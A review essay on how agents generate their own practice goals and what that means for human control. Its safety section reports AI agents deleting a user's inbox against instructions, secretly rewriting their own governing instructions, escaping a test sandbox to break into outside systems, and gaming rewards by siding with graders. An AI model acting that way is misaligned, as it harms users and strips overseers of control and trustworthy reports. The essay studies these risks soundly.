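In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, published in January 2026, Octavio Pappalardo tested practice in worlds that differ from those used for testing. His system, ULEE, trains two policies. A goal-search policy looks for hard goals, and a main policy learns to achieve them. For each new world, the system does the following:

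1. The goal-search policy explores for two episodes, and the system records about one in every 15 states it visits as a candidate goal.
2. A separate network predicts how difficult each candidate would be for the main policy.
3. The system picks a random candidate with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9, or any candidate if none qualifies.
4. The main policy attempts this goal over at least 20 episodes, and the outcome helps to train the difficulty predictor.
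5. The goal-search policy trains on a reward equal to the predicted difficulty of the states it reaches.

The arrangement is adversarial because the goal-search policy gets more reward for finding goals that the main policy can't yet achieve. The main policy never receives the goal as input. It has to infer what to do from its past actions and rewards, because the tests require the same.

ULEE measures difficulty after the main policy has had time to adapt:

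d = 1 − (success rate over the last five episodes).

Suppose the policy fails a goal 15 times, then learns how to achieve it and succeeds in four of the next five episodes. The difficulty is 0.2, so the goal is suitable for practice, although a measure based on first attempts would exclude it as nearly impossible. A goal that the policy achieves half the time at first but always by the end has a difficulty of 0, so it is excluded.

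The worlds are grids of four or six rooms in which the agent sees only the nearest cells. Hidden rules transform objects, for example when the agent puts two of them side by side. In the harder worlds, the agent may have to trigger one or two rules before it can reach the goal. Pappalardo set aside 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and objects for testing in each of two difficulty classes.

Within 20 episodes, ULEE's main policy reached more than twice as many test goals as a random policy or one that had practised with DIAYN. Its average reward rose by up to three times over 30 episodes in the same world, without any change to its weights. Versions with a random goal-search policy soon stopped improving. Measuring difficulty after adaptation mattered more in the harder worlds. But in two of the three sets of worlds, ULEE received no reward on 60% of the tasks.

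ULEE also gave agents a better start when they trained further on 2,048 test tasks with rewards. Its lead over DIAYN and over training from scratch lasted for the whole budget of a billion steps, or about 490,000 per task. Practice took five billion steps, plus another 25% for the goal-search policy, for a total of 6.25 billion. Even if practice had made all the later training unnecessary, it would have taken 12,800 such tasks to save that many steps. That may be worthwhile in a simulator that runs on one graphics card, but a physical robot that took ten steps a second would need almost 20 years to complete the practice. The calculation leaves out tasks that agents never solved when they trained from scratch, which were at least 40% of the total in the two harder sets.

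The choice of goal space affected which tasks benefited. In one version, a goal specified how many objects of each type the world should contain, and in another it specified the agent's position and the exact layout. Pappalardo tested both on a different collection of grid worlds. On a door-unlocking task, the first version earned 0.75 on average and the second 0.02, compared with 0.03 for random actions. In a large empty room with a random starting point, the first earned 0.17 and the second 0.47, compared with 0.15 for random actions. Goals about object counts probably encouraged the agent to change things, while goals about exact layouts gave it more practice in reaching particular places. The scores varied widely between the four runs, but they suggest practice on one kind of goal may save little experience on another.

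### Language-model agents that explore first

ULEE's practice comes on top of later training. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead compared agents given the same total amount of training, so any experience used for exploration left less for the task. They trained small language models in three text-based environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. In some attempts, the model was rewarded for completing a task. In others, it had no task, and its reward was the share it discovered of a list of locations, objects and possible actions.

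The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model completed household tasks, either directly or after a separate phase of exploring and taking notes:

| Mix of training attempts | Directly | After exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| 10 task to 1 exploration | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| 5 task to 1 exploration | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| 1 task to 5 exploration | 79.5% | 73.2% |
| Exploration only | 49.7% | 54.4% |

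Spending a sixth of the training on exploration therefore worked better than training only on tasks, even when the model did not explore before the test. Ye and colleagues chose the 5:1 mix because it did best in this comparison, which may exaggerate its advantage here. It also beat task-only training in the other two environments, though by only 0.3 percentage points in the laboratory. The mix may have helped partly because models learned to react to failure. In failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% with task-only training to 25% with the mix.

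Training only on tasks made models explore less. The same 4-billion-parameter model discovered 28.5% of the listed items before training and 18.8% after. Shallow exploration could also do harm, because it produced incomplete or misleading notes. In the household, a model's success rate fell when it used notes from ten steps of exploration. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model released in November 2025, discovered 89.5% of the items without special training, and its notes raised a smaller model's success rate by 8.6 points on average.

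These agents did not set goals, however. The researchers extracted the list of things to discover from each environment's software, so the exploration reward relied on information that an agent in an unfamiliar place would not have. The study supports setting aside some experience for exploration, but practising self-set goals might be a better or worse use of it.

### Could one hard goal do the same job?

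*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) presents the strongest challenge to goal generation. Its agent attempts the same difficult goal in every episode, without rewards, demonstrations or easier goals to build up to it. In three of the four tasks, a simulated robot arm has to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point has to get through a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each robot task or 400,000 of the maze.

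The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. At the episode lengths used for the random policy, this is about 400,000 to two million steps. Long before it succeeded, the arm had learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Different runs found different solutions: one arm flicked the block into the other bin, while another gently lowered it.

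Liu and colleagues compared this single-goal agent with one that practised easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. The single-goal agent did considerably better in all four tasks.

Bastankhah and colleagues, whose single-target agent uses this method, explain how its implicit reward guides exploration. The agent learns a list of numbers ψ(s) for each state and prefers states whose numbers resemble those of the goal, ψ(g). At first, nearly all states have numbers similar to the goal's. When the agent passes through some of these states without finding the goal, training makes their numbers less similar, so the agent moves on to others. Once it reaches the goal, the numbers for states along the route become more similar to the goal's, and the agent returns to those states. The same pattern appeared in a version without neural networks, so it does not depend on how they generalise.

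Liu and colleagues' agent learned to reach a hard goal without attempting any others, which is good evidence against the assumption that an agent must work through easier goals first. This conflicts with the earlier advice of Andrychowicz and colleagues, but the two groups used different learning algorithms. When Liu and colleagues gave a single goal to a standard algorithm with relabelling, it rarely succeeded. Their own method also failed when one network scored the state, action and goal together instead of comparing separate representations. The agent still trained its policy on many goals drawn from its experience, and the policy was worse when trained on the hard goal alone.

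In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the agent picked at random from goals that people had written. A curriculum based on learning progress might have done better. More importantly, a person had already chosen the target and could describe it as a state. An agent preparing for unknown tasks has no such target, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the skills learned from one hard goal reduce the experience needed to learn the next. Their result counts against generating goals as a way to reach a known state, but it provides little evidence about generating goals to find out what is worth doing or to build skills for later.

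The newest work in this line brings some choice of targets back. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, trained an agent called C-Slerp to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards, demonstrations or a curriculum of goals. Strong curiosity methods did not succeed once in a billion steps. (In the eight-cube task where the best success rate was 15%, agents had to learn from fixed recordings, so the two results are not comparable.)

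C-Slerp places its own intermediate targets between the current state s and the final goal g. It represents each state as a point ψ(s) on a sphere and learns a rotation R that stands for one stage of progress. To decide on a number K of intermediate targets, it calculates

ψ(s)ᵀ R^(K+1) ψ(g)

for different values of K. A higher score means that K + 1 stages fit the distance better, so the agent tends to choose such values. It then spaces the targets evenly along an arc, correcting for the rotation. One cube may need no intermediate target, while a tower may need several, and performance fell substantially when the researchers fixed the number. The agent thus generates subgoals, but only on the way to a goal that someone else supplied.

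### What impossible goals cost

Liu and colleagues also gave their agent an unreachable goal in a maze. It headed towards the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. A person can avoid this by choosing a reachable goal, but an agent that invents its own goals will often choose ones it can't reach.

If a share q of practice goes to impossible goals and teaches the agent nothing, the agent needs P / (1 − q) steps to get the useful practice it would otherwise get in P steps. In Little-Zoo, where 80% of the goals were impossible, choosing goals at random would make practice take about five times as many steps. The arm in the first example would then need 5,000,000 steps of practice, and practising would save experience overall only from the 26th task instead of the sixth.

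Hopeless goals can take up a larger share of an agent's steps than of its attempts, because many episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds. If successful attempts take 64 steps and hopeless ones run for the full 256, an agent that divides its attempts equally between the two spends 80% of its steps on the hopeless ones. The agent also can't quickly tell which goals to drop. To be 95% confident that its success rate on a goal is below 1%, it needs about 300 failures in a row, or 77,000 steps if each attempt takes 256. MAGELLAN reduces the number of steps needed by learning from similar goals.

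An agent can sometimes learn from failed attempts by relabelling them. IMAGINE's agents benefited from imagined goals even though more than half were impossible. ULEE mostly avoids impossible goals because every candidate goal is a state that its goal-search policy has just reached in the same world. For the same reason, it can't propose a goal that neither of its policies has ever achieved.

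## What does an agent's freedom to choose goals mean for human control over it?

Because ULEE practises only states it has already reached, a person could look through recordings of all its goals. This would not be possible for an agent that composes goals nobody has seen achieved. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that there is a trade-off between creativity and control. The more room a system has to produce things its designers did not foresee, the more creative it can be, but the harder it is for them to vouch for the results.

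### Why designers have only indirect control

A designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but one who wants an agent to keep inventing useful skills has to reward something else, such as novelty or learning progress, and hope that useful skills follow. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore distinguish between what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agent pursues. Evolution, for example, selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people with desires of their own. Hunger helped their ancestors survive but now leads many people to overeat.

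Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every gap between an agent's goals and its original incentives as a fault. People can question their inborn desires and pursue justice or art instead, and much of what they value would disappear if they cared only about reproducing. Permanently tying an agent to its original incentives might rule out similar developments. But Ecoffet and colleagues also see fairly strong support for the view that a very capable agent could pursue a meaningless goal indefinitely. The human example is therefore no guarantee that an artificial agent would improve on its incentives.

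They suggest measuring how predictable an open-ended system is by running it for a while, then continuing from the same point several times with different random seeds. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran a small, similar experiment. A language model with 2 billion parameters answered questions, mostly about itself, and chose its own reward for each answer, from 0 to 9. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but the trained models all ended up somewhat different. Some claimed to have feelings, one kind professed loyalty to "the Party", and another got high rewards by declaring its answer a complete draft worth full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the model chose its rewards rather than its goals. Still, a person who inspected one run would have learned little about how the next would turn out.

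Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, conclude that open-ended systems need safety research of their own. Safety tests usually examine a finished model with a fixed objective, whereas an open-ended system has neither a final form nor a fixed objective. Let A be something the system will produce later, such as a goal, h(A) the harm it would do, and M_t what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

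R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t].

The observer accepts A if this risk is at most some threshold ε. But the fact that one goal is acceptable does not guarantee that the next will be. Under the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues, some later goals will also be harder to predict for an observer who stops learning at time t, so an old test becomes less reliable for judging new goals.

This is a good argument for continuing to test an agent for as long as it sets new goals. It is a weaker argument that the goals will be dangerous, because the novelty condition concerns prediction errors, not harm. An agent's next drawing, for example, could be unpredictable and harmless. Sheth and colleagues accept that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The learnability condition is also somewhat encouraging, since an observer who keeps watching will predict any given later goal better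 than one who stopped.

### A bad goal, a bad method or a bad habit

An agent can cause harm by choosing a harmful goal. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that makes one scientific discovery after another. Most of the discoveries may be harmless, but one could help someone create a dangerous biological agent, and nobody could have identified that discovery when the system started.

A harmless goal can also lead to harm if the agent pursues it badly. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it never encountered one in training and never learned that vases are fragile. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported case involving OpenClaw, a software agent with access to a user's email. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting, but the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its working memory. It began deleting the inbox,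 and the user could not stop it remotely. In this case the user had assigned the task. Self-set goals make the problem harder, because people can't write precautions for a goal they don't know about.

Harm may also come from a general habit that the agent acquires by practising many goals, each of them innocent. Suppose a robot arm sets itself a thousand small tasks and finds that pushing harder usually helps. It may then push too hard in a kitchen, although none of its goals specified how much force to use. A person reviewing the goals might well spot a harmful one but would not find this habit.

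### Does varied practice encourage reward-seeking?

Researchers have studied reward-seeking more closely than any other disposition. A reward-seeking model works out what will earn a high score and acts on that instead of simply doing the task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework expresses the pressures that training puts on a trait as measurable quantities. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, offers a hypothesis about one such pressure: more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

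Suppose a model has 10,000 practice attempts. If it uses them all on one game, it can become very good at it, and thinking about the scoring may bring no further benefit. If it spreads them over 1,000 games, it gets only ten attempts at each and learns little about any, but all 10,000 attempts can reinforce a habit that helps in every game.

*Physics of RL* works through a toy version of this argument. If p is the probability that the model reasons about reward in a given attempt, its expected reward is

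p · s + (1 − p) · l,

where s is its average reward when it reasons this way and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the environment. Training raises p as long as s is greater than l, but it also improves both skills, so the outcome depends on which improves faster. In the main example, reward-seeking starts with an advantage and carries over between environments, while the specific skills hardly carry over at all. Above a certain number of environments, reward-seeking then takes over. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the two quantities form a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales.

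The post calls several of these assumptions strong and unrealistic, including the division of all attempts into two types. It also acknowledges that a model can learn which actions earn rewards without ever representing reward, however long it trains. One reader commented that arithmetic is useful in many environments too, so varied training could equally favour ordinary general skills. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training might favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

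Experiments have given mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and that some other authority, such as its users or the law, called for another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the blogger vigji, tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 study compared stages of training rather than more and less varied training, so even its positive result doesn't test the prediction about variety.

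Applying that prediction to agents that set their own goals is an inference. The o3 experiment concerned a language model whose developers supplied the tasks and the rewards. An autotelic agent may practise a wide variety of goals and compute its own rewards, so the analogous habit would be to satisfy its success tests instead of achieving its goals. For instance, if its tests all counted touching an object as picking it up, it could learn to touch objects without picking them up. The inference is more plausible for language models that train on goals they invent than for a small network that maps joint angles to movements, which can hardly reason about how it will be graded. It doesn't apply to agents like those on the simulated island, whose weights never changed.

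Training an agent to behave well in some situations can also improve its behavior in others. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on a range of other safety tests. Samyani and Jozdien replicated the main results with one open model but found much weaker effects in others. In both cases, people chose what to reward, so the results support guiding what an agent practices more than letting it choose for itself.

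### Teaching an agent what to pursue

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* starts from the premise that an agent that ignored people's needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. It proposes agents that still choose their own goals but also learn from people. A teacher could influence which goals the agent can represent or which of them it tends to choose. The approach is based on guided play, in which an adult joins in a child's exploration without dictating every step. Education researchers believe that children learn more this way than from strict instruction or playing alone.

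The agents built so far support only some of the features of human teaching that the paper lists. IMAGINE and DECSTR respond to signals from a partner, but neither can tell when someone is deliberately teaching, learn by watching others or form a model of what the teacher expects. Their partners also can't keep them working on a particular goal. A third agent, GANGSTR, has a model of its teacher, and the teacher can keep it working on a goal, but it still can't tell when someone is deliberately teaching or learn by watching others.

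Even a good teacher would only partly determine the agent's goals. Suppose an IMAGINE-like agent hears its partner describe grasping a ball, throwing a ball and grasping a vase. By swapping words, it can compose the goal of throwing the vase, which the partner never suggested and the descriptions don't rule out. Teaching an agent what to avoid is therefore different from teaching it what is possible, because the agent needs some representation of a prohibition that also covers new combinations.

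What an agent has been taught may not last. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly task to add new instructions to the file governing its behaviour. No one noticed for two weeks that the agent was behaving differently.

### Asking people which goals are worth pursuing

A person could instead approve each goal before the agent practises it. At ten seconds per goal, this would take about 23 minutes for the 136 sentences IMAGINE can compose, but 69 hours for the 25,000 goals in the MAGELLAN experiment. Ecoffet and colleagues expect that human involvement could make a large open-ended search impossibly expensive. They suggest finding out which kinds of human input have the most effect, and training a model of people's preferences to supply the rest.

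OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, but this doesn't rule out dangerous goals, because a goal can be both interesting and dangerous. Sheth and colleagues warn that these models may not reflect human values, and that people will find it harder to judge a system's products as those products become more complex. Language models can also learn to give persuasive but wrong answers if they are rewarded for convincing an evaluator.

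Human approval works best when a person can recognise a harmful goal from its description. It would help less with the vacuum cleaner, because "clean the living room" sounds harmless, and it would not stop the robot arm from pushing too hard.

### Somewhere safe to explore

A robot contained in a simulator can break vases without doing real damage, and people can examine how it behaves as well as what it is trying to do. They may therefore notice harmful methods and habits that a list of its goals would not reveal. The agents on the simulated island, for example, were contained by having no access to the internet or to the simulator's source code.

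Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from unexpected failures when agents move from simulation to the real world. They suggested rehearsing this move by training an agent in a rough simulator and then testing it in a more accurate one. This is cheaper than building real obstacle courses, but would miss anything that both simulators get wrong. Containing an agent also can't make a dangerous discovery harmless once someone reads about it.

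Exploring in the real world from the start is even harder, because an agent often discovers that an action is disastrous by trying it. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple benchmark for this problem, in which an agent must find as many new ways of moving as it can without ever crashing into a wall.

A contained environment may also fail to contain the agent. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. The agent had not invented its own goal, since OpenAI had assigned the task and relaxed some of the usual restrictions to see what its models could do. But the incident shows that designers can't assume a capable agent will stay inside an environment they meant to be closed. This is far less of a problem for a robot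 arm simulated on a single computer than for a language model that can write and run programs.

### Does guidance narrow the search it protects?

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies that hope to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell one another. The second would probably make much less progress, but the first might publish discoveries that make weapons more effective. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes.

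Some people go further and argue that safety measures for open-ended systems will either fail or restrict the systems so much that they lose their purpose. Sheth and colleagues discuss this as an objection to their own position. For example, one measure they suggest would keep exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. A robot arm under this rule could learn to slide a puck a little faster each day, but might never discover that it can throw one. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict all open-ended research, and that finding risks early could prevent harsher regulation later.

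The experiments on goal generation partly support the critics. IMAGINE could not form goals about flowers because its partner never used the word, and ELLM's language model never suggested the wood pickaxe that its agents needed. But in Crafter, OMNI's agents learned more tasks when a language model filtered out the boring ones. Ecoffet and colleagues also cite experiments in which human input made a search for novelty more efficient. Guidance can reduce the range of goals an agent attempts while increasing the number it masters. However, these experiments measured learning, and a filter designed to prevent harm might hinder it more.

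Sheth and colleagues believe that safety, speed and novelty form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They offer examples but no proof, and a simulated robot arm isolated from the outside world could invent strange goals very quickly without endangering anyone. The trade-off is more convincing where mistakes have real consequences, and they would allow freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine.

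How many goals a restriction rules out also depends on what people restrict. A list of approved goals excludes every goal its writers didn't think of, while a limit on how hard a robot's gripper can squeeze excludes only goals that need more force. The force limit also applies to goals the robot has yet to invent.
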